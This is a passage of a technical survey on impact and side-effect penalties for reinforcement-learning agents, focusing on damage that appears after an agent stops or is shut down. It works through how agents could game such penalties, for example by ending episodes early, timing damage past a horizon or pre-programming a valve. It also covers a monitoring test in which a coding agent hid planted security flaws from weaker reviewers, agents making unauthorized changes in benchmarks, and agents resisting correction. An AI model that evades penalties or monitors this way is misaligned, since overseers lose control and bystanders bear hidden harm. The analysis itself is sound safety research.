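The same effect weakens the paper's result on interference. Krakovna and colleagues prove that, in a world without chance events, an agent with no task reward can't do better than the default policy, such as doing nothing. But the proof gives every step a weight of 1 − γ, so it doesn't cover an agent that can reach a terminal state. Suppose a customer will eat the sushi at step 20, and a later task that needs the dish always takes 3 steps. This task contributes about 0.15 · βF(i) to the agent's return if the agent does nothing, but 0.97 · βF(i) if it ends the episode at step 5, while the dish is still there. The agent therefore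 has a reason to end the episode before the customer eats the sushi, even though it doesn't touch the sushi itself.

A designer could reduce the problem by letting some time pass before the later task begins. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) point out that later activity needn't start in exactly the state where the agent stopped, and that the value of a final state can be an average over several possible starting states. If these starting states included the storeroom 50 or 500 steps after delivery, many later tasks would start after the flood and fail. The designer would still have to decide how long the delay could be.

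### The grid-world experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in four kinds of grid world, where the agent earns 1 for reaching a goal or collecting a coin. Sushi reuses the conveyor-belt restaurant from the 2018 experiments and tests whether the agent removes the dish. In Vase, the shortest path runs into a vase. In Box, a box blocks the way, and the quickest way past it is to push it into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently. The agent can instead push the box to the right and leave it movable, but it can't restore the starting state either way. Soko-coin has two or three boxes and the same number of coins, and the agent reaches the coins faster by pushing boxes where it can't retrieve them.

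The researchers compared the method with no extra reward and with a reversibility reward, which counts only whether the agent can return to the starting state. The agents drew 10 later tasks at a time. An exact version stored the value of every later task, and an approximate version estimated the values with a small neural network. For each agent, the researchers tried eight values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest one at which the exact agents still earned the full task reward and the approximate agents at least 90 percent of it.

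The table gives the average number of interferences (for Sushi) or side effects (for the rest) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes:

| Extra reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Later tasks, exact, no reference agent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
| Later tasks, exact, with reference agent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Out of memory |
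| Later tasks, approximate, no reference agent | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Later tasks, approximate, with reference agent | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility reward failed in Box and Soko-coin because the agent couldn't return to the starting state whatever it did, so it lost no further reward by getting a box stuck. The exact version of the later-task agent, when used with the reference agent, avoided every side effect in the worlds where it could run. The approximate version was less reliable. With three boxes, it still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no extra reward.

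None of these worlds included damage after termination. A vase breaks when the agent hits it and a box is stuck as soon as it reaches the corner, so all the damage is already present in the final state. The door example is a worked illustration, not an experiment. The researchers also didn't compare the method with a version that gives the final state no special weight. The results support the idea of preserving later tasks, but they provide little evidence about late effects.

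Schimpf and Fluri, in *Open Problems in Negative Side Effect Minimization*, object that the evidence comes from a few small environments and offers no guarantee for others. They also argue that the reference agent makes uncertainty worse, because simulating inaction from the start of the episode lets prediction errors accumulate for longer than a stepwise baseline does. In the AXRP interview, Krakovna raised a related worry that the longer an agent runs, the less relevant a world in which it never acted becomes. She suggested resetting the comparison when the agent completes a subtask, but called this ad hoc.

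A later paper, *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), also questions the use of a reward for this purpose. It notes that both AUP and the future-task method use an auxiliary reward to protect the agent's own options. A large enough task reward can outweigh that protection. The paper instead makes avoiding harm to others a constraint and lets the agent pursue its own objective only within that constraint.

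### A new goal at an unknown time

Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, place the future-task method in a more general theory. The agent starts out knowing only which goals are plausible, and at some later step the designer reveals the true one. If the chance of this is p at every step, the agent's best policy until then is to maximize

R′(s) = (1 − p) · (average reward in s) + p · (average attainable utility from s)

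with a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. Both averages run over the plausible goals. The future-task method is approximately the case where each plausible goal is to be in one particular state.

The theory separates two numbers that Krakovna and colleagues combine into one. In their method, γ = 0.99 means both that a new task arrives after about 100 steps on average and that each further step of the new task reduces its value by 1 percent. With separate numbers, a designer could keep the 100-step average by setting p = 0.01 and lower the discount to 0.1 percent per step by setting γ = 0.999. A later task that takes 500 steps would then be worth 0.61 instead of 0.007.

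The plausible goals can also give a reward at every step. If a goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the storeroom is dry, a flood m steps after the switch removes a fraction γᵐ of its value, even if the agent could have finished some other task first. Such a goal handles the slow flood better than one that the agent completes on arrival, although the discount factor still shrinks the loss.

The theory assumes that the agent can't influence when the designer reveals the goal, but Turner and colleagues warn that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it. They also show that as the expected wait for the true goal grows without limit, the agent can't do better than maximize the average reward, so it no longer has a reason to keep its options open.

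They tested AUP against an agent without a penalty in two of the earlier grid worlds, Options and Damage. Both agents acted for 10 steps of a 20-step episode. Each agent's score was the reward from those steps plus the most an agent could earn on the true goal from then on. Across 1,000 random goals, AUP scored higher on 78 percent in Options but on only 49 percent in Damage, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference. When the true goal was to reach the target without the side effect, AUP led by 472 points in Options and 495 in Damage. When that goal was reversed, AUP trailed by only 2 points in Options and 20 in Damage.

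The advantages are large because the score includes rewards far beyond the end of the episode. With a discount factor of 0.996, a loss of 2 points per step adds up to 500 points. The score is therefore closer to a test of lasting harm than a count of side effects at the last step would be. But any damage the agents caused happened during the first 10 steps, so the experiment doesn't test damage that begins after the agent has finished.

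### When only the final state counts

A simpler approach is to give a value only to the final state. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do this, using values that can belong to other agents. They show that the future-task reward takes the same form without discounting, because 1 − γ is then zero.

With discounting, the two differ in how they treat an agent that takes longer. Suppose the final state has a value of −10 because the agent has left a mess. With γ = 0.99, an agent judged only on its final state loses 9.0 if it ends at step 10, 3.7 if it ends at step 100, and nothing if it never ends, so it has a reason to keep running. Under the future-task weights, the penalty for the same lasting mess is 10 no matter when the agent stops.

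Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge this incentive. They prove that it disappears if there is no discounting, every step gives negative reward, and the agent can always reach an ending, because an agent that ran forever would then accumulate infinitely negative reward. A robot that earns reward while it works doesn't meet the second condition.

*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proposes distance-impact penalties, which use a measure of the distance between states. The paper proves that the penalty depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. In its grid worlds, the penalties prevented side effects and still let the agent complete its task.

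A simple sum shows how a penalty at every step can depend only on the end. Let d(s) be the distance between state s and the state the designer wants to preserve, and penalize the agent at each step for the change in d. Without discounting, the intermediate distances cancel:

[d(s₁) − d(s₀)] + [d(s₂) − d(s₁)] + … + [d(s_T) − d(s_T₋₁)] = d(s_T) − d(s₀)

An agent that moves a chair and puts it back incurs no penalty overall. Under the future-task method, it would lose some extra reward while the chair was out of place, because that method also gives weight to states before the final one.

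Judging only the final impact makes sense if the world stops changing when the agent does, but otherwise it misses effects that appear later. When the robot delivers the crate, the storeroom is dry and the only visible difference is an open valve. Most measures of distance would count this as a small change, whether the valve leads to a storeroom or a ditch. The measure would need to include a forecast of what happens next to distinguish the two. The penalty would also miss temporary harm, such as a flood that the robot pumps out before the last step.

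There seems to have been little direct follow-up. *Reward Design for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes Griffin's plan for a student project to develop his group's earlier work on impact penalties, but reports no results.

### Time-outs and true endings

Before giving the final state a value, the designer has to know why the episode stopped. Pardo and colleagues give a rule for the task reward. After a step that earns reward r and leads to state s′, the learner should adjust its estimate toward

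r, if the environment has truly ended the episode

r + γ · v(s′), otherwise, including at a time-out

where v(s′) is its current estimate of the rewards still to come. A true ending leaves nothing more to earn, whereas a time-out only stops the collection of data.

If the learner treats both as endings, it gets conflicting targets for the same state, depending on whether time ran out there. Pardo and colleagues show this in a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in another, a penalty of 1 per move and a limit of three steps. The agent that treated time-outs as endings always went toward the nearer goal, even when it couldn't get there in time. The agent that used the rule learned to go for the reward of 50. But if the time limit is a real part of the task, a time-out is a true ending.

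The distinction matters for the future-task method because its pseudocode stops the episode after T_max steps but sets D = 1 only in terminal states. If time runs out first, no state gets the full weight. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, the weights add up to only 0.64β. Damage at the last step reduces the agent's return by 0.0037β instead of 0.37β, so an agent that knows how much time is left has a reason to delay its most damaging actions until then. Adding the estimate v(s′), as Pardo and colleagues recommend, restores the missing weight, because v(s′) includes the extra rewards that the agent would have collected if the episode had continued.

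Their rule covers only the rewards an agent can still earn. Side effects raise another case, in which someone switches the robot off for good at a deadline. The task reward stops, but the storeroom still exists:

| Why the episode stops | Task reward after the stop | Value of later tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The robot completes its task | None | Full weight on the final state |
| The designer cuts training short | Estimated from the last state | Included in the same estimate |
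| Someone shuts the robot down for good | None | Full weight on the final state |

In the last case, a learner that sets all value after the final state to zero also leaves out the damage. The designer has to end the task reward there but still count the value of later tasks.

The accuracy of an estimate at a time-out also depends on the learner's experience of what comes next. Suppose the flood takes 150 steps, and every training episode starts with the valve shut and stops after 100 steps. The learner never sees water reach the storeroom, so its estimate for an open valve doesn't include the flood. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states to give the agent wider experience. The designer could start some episodes with the water already on its way, but would need to know where the water goes.

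## Judging the world after the agent is gone

AUP and relative reachability measure harm by what the agent itself can still do, and an agent that is off can do nothing. A designer can instead measure harm by the state of the world, or by the prospects of the people still living in it. Such a measure can count a flood that comes after the agent's last step, if the flood falls within the period it covers.

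### Comparing worlds with and without the AI

Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that starts only if a signal gets through a wire, part of which is something noisy, such as an unstable gas, that has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. The AI has a low impact if the world where it starts closely resembles the world where the signal is blocked. The AI never runs in the second world, so shutting it down in the first doesn't make the two equal by definition, though it can with attainable utility.

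The two worlds always differ in some physical detail, so the designer needs a coarser description. The first proposal uses a list of millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V_w is the list of values in world w, the penalty is

R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

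Nobody has to measure these quantities, because the AI estimates the probabilities itself. The hope is that an AI can't gain much power without disturbing some of them. The designer has to leave out anything tied too closely to the AI, such as its own electricity consumption, but could include the whole county's.

The dates of the listed quantities determine how far ahead this penalty applies. If the list includes the water level in the storeroom one year from now, the penalty covers a flood in month 11 that leaves the room under water, but it doesn't directly cover a flood in month 13. A designer could list the water level at many dates, but the last date would still be a cutoff.

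Taking the maximum can also make R small when the AI's effect is large. Suppose that without the AI the world would end up in one of 100 equally likely combinations of values, and that with the AI it would end up in one of 100 other equally likely combinations. No combination's probability changes by more than 0.01, so R is only 0.01. With billions of quantities there are far more combinations, and R could be tiny even for a disaster if its details were hard to predict. Adding up the differences would avoid this, since the sum in the example is 2, the highest possible value. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could work.

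Their second proposal replaces the quantities with a large set of utility functions, chosen to include whatever people might care about:

R = max over u′ and S of |E(u′ | S, X) − E(u′ | S, ¬X)|

Here u′ is one of the utility functions and S is a set of other facts about the world. If some u′ depends on the storeroom staying dry for the next century, a flood in year 90 can raise the penalty. This version has no fixed window, but it misses harm to anything that none of the utility functions depends on.

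### Whether anyone could tell in 50 years

A third proposal is based on detectability. If someone lived in London in the 19th century and no trace of them remains, they probably had very little impact. Armstrong and Levinstein apply the same test to an AI, using a slice of the future that might lie 50 years ahead:

R = E′(|P(g | X, b) − P(g | ¬X, b)|)

Here g stands for the events in that slice, and b for what was known before the AI started. P belongs to an ideal reasoner with access to the whole slice, and E′ is the AI's estimate of what that reasoner would conclude. The aim is for R to equal 0.

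An ideal reasoner with all the data might detect any AI, however careful. So the paper also gives a version in which the reasoner receives a random fraction ρ of the data:

R = the smallest ρ at which E′(P(g^ρ | X, b) / P(g^ρ | ¬X, b)) > 10, or the same holds for the inverse ratio

where g^ρ is the sampled data. An AI that has reorganized the world leaves traces everywhere, so a small sample gives it away. This R is therefore small when the impact is large. Put into U = u − μR as it stands, it would reward the AI for leaving traces, so the designer has to reverse it, for example by using 1 − R or 1/R.

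Either version examines a single date. A flood in year 60 must come from something that already exists in year 50, such as a running timer, so the slice contains some evidence of it, but possibly very little. Suppose the timer leaves one conclusive trace of the AI and a flood leaves 1,000, and count the AI as detected once the sample has an even chance of including a trace, which is a simpler threshold than the paper's ratio of 10. Detection then takes half the data for the timer and about 0.07 percent of the data for the flood. Delaying the flood past year 50 therefore halves the penalty if the penalty is 1 − R, and cuts it by a factor of about 700 if it is 1/R.

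Damage that people repair before year 50 may also leave few traces. Detectability also differs from harm. If burst pipes flood storerooms whether or not the AI ever ran, a flood is weak evidence that it did, while a harmless plaque bearing its name would be very strong evidence.

### Effects that nobody can predict

Suppose an AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter on the day of a very close election. The voter has apricots instead of biscuits, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. Armstrong and Levinstein want this to count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such an election. Their formulas give that result. Before the election, the AI can't tell which breakfast would help which candidate, so Alice's estimated chance of winning is the same with and without the AI.

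An uncertain effect can still be penalized. If the AI estimates that opening the valve raises the probability of a flood from 1 percent to 30 percent, a comparison of probabilities includes the difference of 0.29. The penalty disappears only when the AI expects the same probability whether or not it opens the valve.

The more distant a consequence is, the harder it tends to be for the AI to predict. The AI may be sure that the storeroom will flood next year, but have no idea whether the disruption will help or hurt a particular business 30 years later. Its forecasts for that business are then nearly the same with or without the flood, so the penalty fades with time even without a discount factor. This is partly intended. Armstrong and Levinstein expect it to help separate small accidental effects from large deliberate ones, since an AI that is deliberately working toward a distant result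 must be able to predict it to some extent.

The robot's flood is only a by-product, however, and a robot that predicts water flow badly will get a smaller penalty for the same flood. The AI also computes R with its own model of the world, and Armstrong and Levinstein worry about what would happen if it changed that model.

Their way of getting useful work from such an AI opens another gap. The designer exempts the AI's output message O by assuming the same message in both worlds:

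R = max over w of |P(V_w | X, O) − P(V_w | ¬X, O)|

In the world without the AI, a random generator happens to produce O. If O tells the staff to open a valve next spring, they open it in both worlds and the storeroom floods in both, so the flood adds nothing to R. This penalty therefore doesn't cover effects that come through people's later actions, however soon they occur. The paper acknowledges that the message can still be very dangerous.

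### Other people's prospects

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues let those who come after the agent be the judges. When the agent's episode ends, it receives a share of the future reward that others can expect:

Before the end: r = α₁ · r₁

At the last step: r = α₁ · r₁ + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

The agent's own reward is r₁, and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a possible value function for somebody else, with probability P(V). The "caring coefficients" α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and other people's prospects. Neither V nor P(V) requires the agent to keep running.

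V can describe people with fixed habits, whereas the future-task reward assumes the best policy for each later task. If the next occupant doesn't know about the valve and won't close it, V includes the flood.

V can also have its own discount factor. Suppose the next occupant gains 1 per step while the storeroom is dry, and the robot would lose 0.5 if all of this value were lost. If the robot finishes almost immediately and V has a discount factor of 0.99, the robot opens the valve when the flood is more than about 160 steps away, the same limit as in the rollout for the closable valve. With a discount factor of 0.999, the limit is about 1,600 steps. But if the occupant moves out before the flood and the designer has included nobody who comes later, the robot loses nothing from the flood.

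The paper's main experiment is a small grid world modeled on Minecraft. Two agents arrive one after the other, and each has to build a box in a factory that needs a key, but there is only one key. With α₂ = 0, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't finish its task. With a small positive α₂, the first agent puts the key back before it leaves. At higher values, it also carries extra materials to the factory for the second agent, which sometimes sets the first agent back more than it helps the second.

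This experiment comes closer to testing late effects than most side-effect experiments do. The first agent breaks nothing when it walks out with the key, and the harm comes only when the second agent needs the key. But no process, such as a leak, continues in between, so the first agent can foresee the harm from the key's position alone.

The researchers calculated exact thresholds for α₂ in a version where both agents act at once. The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key and saves the second agent 90, so it returns the key if α₂ is above 1/90. If α₂ is above 1, the first agent lets the second use the key first.

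A large coefficient can lead the agent to control what others do after it has left, which goes beyond avoiding side effects. In another example, a second agent owns a garden on the shortest path to an exit and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. With a coefficient of 10 for the owner, the first agent gives up 50 points to build a fence, which forces a third agent to take a longer route. The paper offers a variant that caps each V at its value in the starting state, so the agent gains nothing by improving anyone's prospects beyond that level. Even then, an agent can cause some harm and do just enough good to offset it.

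Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that real agents don't take turns in this way. They also acknowledge that they haven't shown how to obtain a realistic set of value functions, and that different people's rewards may be on very different scales.

### A true goal that arrives later

Turner and colleagues treat their problem of a goal revealed at an unknown time as a game between an assistant and a person, who reveals the goal at step t. Until then, the assistant's situation is like that of a driver without a passenger, who does best to wait where many likely customers are within reach. The assistant maximizes the expected value of

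(1 − γ) · [R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γᵗR̄(s_t)] + γᵗ⁺¹ · POWER(s_t)

R̄ is the average reward over the plausible goals. POWER is the average, over the same goals, of the most the assistant could achieve after the current step, scaled to a per-step figure. The weights on the two parts add up to 1. With γ = 0.99 and a goal revealed at step 100, the first part has a weight of 0.64 and the second 0.36.

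Side effects still count if they occur after the person reveals the goal. Suppose every plausible goal gives a reward of 1 per step while the storeroom is dry, and nobody can stop a flood that arrives at step 150. With a discount factor of 0.99, the flood removes 0.99¹⁵⁰, or 22 percent, of the total value, whether the person reveals the goal at step 10 or step 100.

What happens after shutdown is less clear, because POWER measures what the assistant can achieve and the theory doesn't include shutdown. Since the rewards depend on the state of the world, a designer could add shutdown in two ways. The first is to make being off a final state with zero reward, so that a later flood makes no difference. The second is to let the world keep changing while the assistant can do nothing. Only the second evaluates the world rather than the assistant, because a dry storeroom keeps earning reward after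 shutdown and the flood still counts.

The theory also suggests setting AUP's penalty weight, λ, to p/(1 − p), the odds that the person reveals the goal at any given step. Under this formula, λ approaches zero as p does, although the paper concludes that it grows without limit. The penalty is therefore weaker when correction is expected later. For example, λ is 0.11 if the assistant expects to wait 10 steps on average, and about 0.001 if it expects to wait 1,000.

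### How SafeLife runs the world on

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) scores side effects more directly, by continuing the simulation after the agent has finished. If the agent's episode ends at step t, the simulator runs the level for another 1,000 steps. It also runs an untouched copy of the level for t + 1,000 steps.

The score compares how often a given type of cell was present in each grid square during those 1,000 steps in the two runs, then measures how much work it would take to turn one pattern into the other. Moving a cell by one square counts as about 0.2, moving it by five squares as about 0.76, and adding or removing a cell as 1.

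Because the score is an average over 1,000 states, lasting damage that begins k steps after the episode counts for 1 − k/1,000 of what immediate damage would. The weight falls in a straight line, so it stays much higher than a discount factor would allow for most of the window and then reaches zero:

| Damage begins, steps after the end | SafeLife score | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.996 |
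|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 or more | 0 | 0.00004 or less | 0.02 or less |

Wainwright and Eckersley chose 1,000 states to average out random events, but this also happens to capture late effects. Patterns in SafeLife usually settle down or start repeating in far fewer than 1,000 steps, so the cutoff rarely matters there, but it would for slower processes such as rust.

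The extra steps make one of the benchmark's tests possible. The agent has to reach an exit by crossing either a fragile green pattern or a random yellow one. Either pattern looks disturbed right after the agent crosses it, but the yellow one soon grows back and the green one doesn't. A score taken when the agent reached the exit could miss this difference.

The researchers trained agents with and without a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. In this table, 0 is a perfect side-effect score, and yellow cells score about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone:

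| Task | Penalty weight | Task performance | Green side effects | Yellow side effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, no random cells | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.42 | 0.21 | – |
| Remove patterns, no random cells | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | – |
| | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | – |
| Remove patterns, with random cells | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| Reach the exit | 0 | 64% of levels | 0.62 | – |
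| | 0.1 | 6.7% of levels | 0.65 | – |

The penalty helped in static levels. In levels where random cells kept appearing, it gave the agent a reason to destroy their source, which explains the jump from 0.09 to 0.91. When the agent had to reach an exit, the penalty nearly stopped it from finishing and didn't protect the green pattern.

None of these agents received the side-effect score during training. Wainwright and Eckersley reserve it for testing, because an agent trained on it would learn to protect green cells rather than to avoid side effects in general. The score therefore gives an agent no reason either to push damage past step 1,000 or to avoid doing so.

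Turner and colleagues said they followed this method in their SafeLife tests of AUP, but the comparison they described stops at the end of the episode. If their code kept the extra 1,000 steps, their results include late damage that the described comparison would miss. This would also apply to their weakest result for reward, on a task with many green cells, where AUP earned less reward than an agent without a penalty and still caused 63 percent of that agent's side effects.

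### Agent benchmarks that look again later

Some recent benchmarks for language-model agents also let time pass before checking the result. *SynthDCB* (2026) tests agents that control simulated devices in a world that advances minute by minute. The agent stops acting as soon as it signals that it has finished. If the task has an evaluation horizon, the simulation then continues without the agent until that fixed time. Otherwise, the benchmark checks the state at the moment the agent finished.

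Suppose an agent turns a heater up too high and finishes five minutes later, when the room is still comfortable. The agent would pass a check made then, even though the room would be too hot an hour later. If the check is made at a fixed horizon instead, the agent can't hide the result by finishing early. It can still hide the result by turning up the heater just before the horizon, though this is harder to do on purpose if the agent doesn't know the date.

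*SynthDCB* is unusual because it keeps the world running after the agent has finished. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) tests whether an agent plans for delayed effects, but the agent is still working when they arrive. The agent buys stock for a business, and its decisions change the sales figures and cash it sees later.

Evaluation ends sooner in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes how processes keep running between the agent's actions, but the verifier runs when the agent declares it has finished or runs out of time. An agent could therefore pass while leaving behind a script that will fill the disk three weeks later.

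A benchmark can also judge actions instead of outcomes, so that it doesn't have to choose a date. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gives agents 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, each with a list of the changes the user has authorized. Any other change counts in full as collateral damage as soon as the agent makes it, even if it is a calendar entry for next year.

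Of 2,211 runs with 11 models, 15.2 percent included an unauthorized change, as did 12.8 percent of the runs that achieved the user's goal. The rate ranged from 5.5 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 percent for Qwen 3.5 Plus, both older than today's leading models. Many of the unauthorized changes came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked first. On the other tasks, 4.1 percent of successful runs included an unauthorized change.

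These figures measure breaches of permission, not how much harm followed. An authorized action with a harmful late effect passes this test. If the user has told the robot it may open the valve, the flood doesn't count as a breach, whenever it comes.

### Overseers in place of Q-values

Benchmarks judge an agent from outside, but a similar judgment can feed back into the penalty. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* does this by replacing AUP's Q-values with scores from a group of overseers, which can be smaller language models, simple rules or anything else that produces a number. The penalty for action a is

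Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where qᵢ is the score from overseer i and a₀ is a safe default, such as doing nothing. The agent picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own score for the action. After each round, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the penalty weight:

new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

The designer chooses α, the acceptable average loss, and η, which scales the adjustments to λ. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a bad outcome (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285 and a good one lowers it by 0.015. It therefore takes 19 good outcomes to offset the increase from one bad outcome, which keeps the long-run rate of bad outcomes near 5 percent.

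In the main test, a coding agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. It spent the most effort on one patch, and in about half the cases it had secret instructions to hide a security flaw in that patch. A weaker model reviewed each patch ten times, seeing only four random files from the project each time. The default was the patch on which the agent had spent the least effort.

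| Rule for choosing a patch | Patches with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 12.0% |
| Target α = 0.05 | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Target α = 0.10 | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Target α = 0.20 | 17.0% | 17.7% |
| No penalty | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The method stayed close to its targets, but with a 5 percent target it lost most of the possible gain from the stronger patches. In a text-based adventure game, a 10 percent target reduced ethical violations from 21.5 to 10.9 percent, while the reward fell from 54 to 49.

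A third test compared the adaptive method with AUP in a grid world where wildlife is dense in summer and sparse in winter. Both used the same Q-values, with a discount factor of 0.99, but AUP kept λ fixed. The two caused harm at nearly the same rate, and the adaptive method earned a reward of 70 while AUP earned 62.

A security flaw can have a late effect, because an attacker may not use it until long after the coding agent has finished. The reviewers could still mark the patch down immediately, since their scores depend on the code and not on how long the agent will run. Such a score can reflect only the late effects that the overseer foresees. If no overseer realizes that the valve leads to the storeroom, opening it may score the same as leaving it shut. Δ is then zero, and raising λ makes no difference. The paper's guarantee excludes this case by assuming that every action other than the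 default has a penalty above zero.

λ is adjusted using harm over a shorter period than the overseers consider. In the coding test, the researchers had planted the flaws, so the system learned right away whether it had chosen a bad patch. In the grid world, harm was counted at the step the agent entered an occupied cell. None of the tests made the system wait for harm to appear.

The paper does prove a bound for losses that become known up to D rounds late. After n rounds, the average loss is at most

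α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + D + 1) / n

where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ̄ is a weight high enough that the agent always chooses the default. A delay of up to 1,000 rounds therefore adds up to 10 percentage points to the bound after 10,000 rounds, and 1 point after 100,000. The damage from the early rounds still happens, and the system only becomes more careful afterwards. A loss that surfaces after people have retired the system doesn't change λ at all.

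The bound also requires the system to wait until a round's loss is known before recording it. If the system records a zero because nothing has gone wrong yet, λ falls and the agent becomes less cautious. With the values above, 100 rounds of slow leaks would lower λ by 1.5 before the damage appeared.

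## Moving, infinite and assumed end dates

Turner's 2018 penalty has a fixed end date, so an agent can delay its most damaging actions until the epoch is nearly over. A designer could keep the penalty but make the epoch infinite, move its end forward as the agent runs, or choose the end at random. The designer could also calculate the penalty as if nobody would ever switch the agent off.

### An epoch without end

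An infinite epoch has no last step, so the agent can't delay side effects until after it. But Turner's long-term penalty compares what the agent could achieve at the end of the epoch, and small actions rarely matter by then. Making one paperclip, the reference action that sets the unit of impact, uses a little energy that makes no difference a thousand years later. Turner writes in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that an infinite epoch would therefore probably send the long-term version of the unit to zero. That would trigger the failsafe, which makes the agent do nothing.

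A very long but finite epoch keeps the unit slightly above zero, which avoids the failsafe. However, large effects can fade too. For example, a flood that people clean up within ten years hardly shows in a comparison made after 100 years.

The robot's expected lifetime adds to the problem. Suppose it expects a 0.1 percent chance of shutdown at every step. Suppose also that the flood would have a scaled long-term penalty of 20 if the robot were sure to keep running. The flood can lower the robot's prospects at the end of the epoch only if the robot is still running then. With an epoch of 1,000 steps, the penalty is 7.4 and the robot leaves the valve alone. With 5,000 steps, the penalty is 0.13, below the limit of 1, and the robot opens the valve. The penalty drops below the limit at about 3,000 steps, so the robot floods the storeroom if the epoch is longer than that.

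An inaction rollout that averages over all future steps needs no unit of impact, and a designer can extend its window by raising the discount factor towards 1. Raising it from 0.99 to 0.9999 means that a permanent flood starting at step 1,000 counts for 0.90 of an immediate permanent one, up from 0.00004. But a flood that starts immediately and lasts 500 steps then counts for 0.05 of a permanent one, down from 0.99, because the average gives more weight to the dry steps that follow. As the discount factor approaches 1, the weight of temporary harm of any fixed length approaches zero.

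### A window that moves with the agent

The window could instead cover a fixed number of steps from the present, so that its end never gets closer. Turner suspected that planning this way would be dynamically inconsistent, meaning that the agent could judge an action differently in advance than at the moment of decision, even if it had learned nothing in between. He proved that his own penalty is dynamically consistent as long as the unit of impact stays fixed.

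Suppose the window covers the next 10 steps, and any flood inside it incurs a flat penalty of 0.5. The robot can reach the valve at step 5, and the storeroom floods 8 steps after the valve opens. The long route is still worth 0.9.

| When the robot decides | Window ends at | Flood due at | Return from opening the valve at step 5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | Step 10 | Step 13 | 1.0 | Plans to open the valve |
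| Step 5 | Step 15 | Step 13 | 0.5 | Takes the long route |

The robot learns nothing new between the two decisions, and only the window moves. With a fixed end at step 20, both calculations would include the flood.

The robot's ability to foresee that it will change its mind is a bigger problem than the wasted walk to the valve, because it gives the robot a reason at step 0 to commit itself in advance. Suppose it can program the building's control system to open the valve at step 5, and doing so reduces its reward by 0.02. The flood at step 13 is outside the current window, so this plan earns 0.98. Once the program is running, the flood is part of the stepwise baseline, and the robot incurs no penalty for letting it happen.

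A designer can remove the disagreement by giving each action its own window, which starts when the agent acts. At step 0, the robot then predicts that opening the valve at step 5 will incur the penalty. This makes its judgments consistent, but the robot can still avoid the penalty by programming the control system at step 0, because the window for that action closes at step 10, before the flood.

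Time-inconsistency can also arise without a moving window. In *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?*, Armstrong (2020) concludes that the cause is the use of attainable utilities, which depend on the agent's best possible future actions, and not the stepwise baseline, which resets at every step. If a stepwise penalty doesn't depend on the agent's options, it depends only on the previous and current states. It is then an ordinary reward function, and an agent maximizing it has no interest in restricting its later choices. An agent with a penalty on attainable utilities does have such an interest, as in his subagent examples.

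Armstrong notes, however, that an agent that wants to stop itself from going south later could either remove that action or change the world so that going south has the same effect as some other action. The second option leaves its set of actions unchanged, so the agent technically counts as time-consistent, but the result is almost the same as removing the action.

### A random end date

If the agent doesn't know when the window closes, it can't time a side effect for the step just after. If the window has a 1 percent chance of closing at every step, the effect is on average equivalent to a discount factor of 0.99, so a flood 500 steps away counts for 0.7 percent as much as an immediate one.

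The random date removes the reason to wait, since the chance that the window stays open for the next 100 steps is always the same. But it still weakens the penalty on late effects. To make the robot avoid a flood 500 steps away, the designer would have to raise λ from 0.5 to about 15, which would also make the penalty for every immediate effect 30 times as large.

Under other distributions, the robot can again have an incentive to wait. If the end is equally likely to fall anywhere in the first 100 steps, a flood with a 30-step delay has a 70 percent chance of counting when the robot opens the valve at the start. If the end has not come by step 60 and the robot opens the valve then, the chance is 25 percent. From step 70, it is zero.

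A designer could also limit the agent's task horizon by giving it a goal that makes it prefer shutdown after a set time. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) doubt that any duration is both long enough for the agent to be capable and short enough for it to be safe. Such an agent has no reason to plan for the distant future, but it also has no reason to avoid side effects that occur after shutdown, such as those of leaving a valve open.

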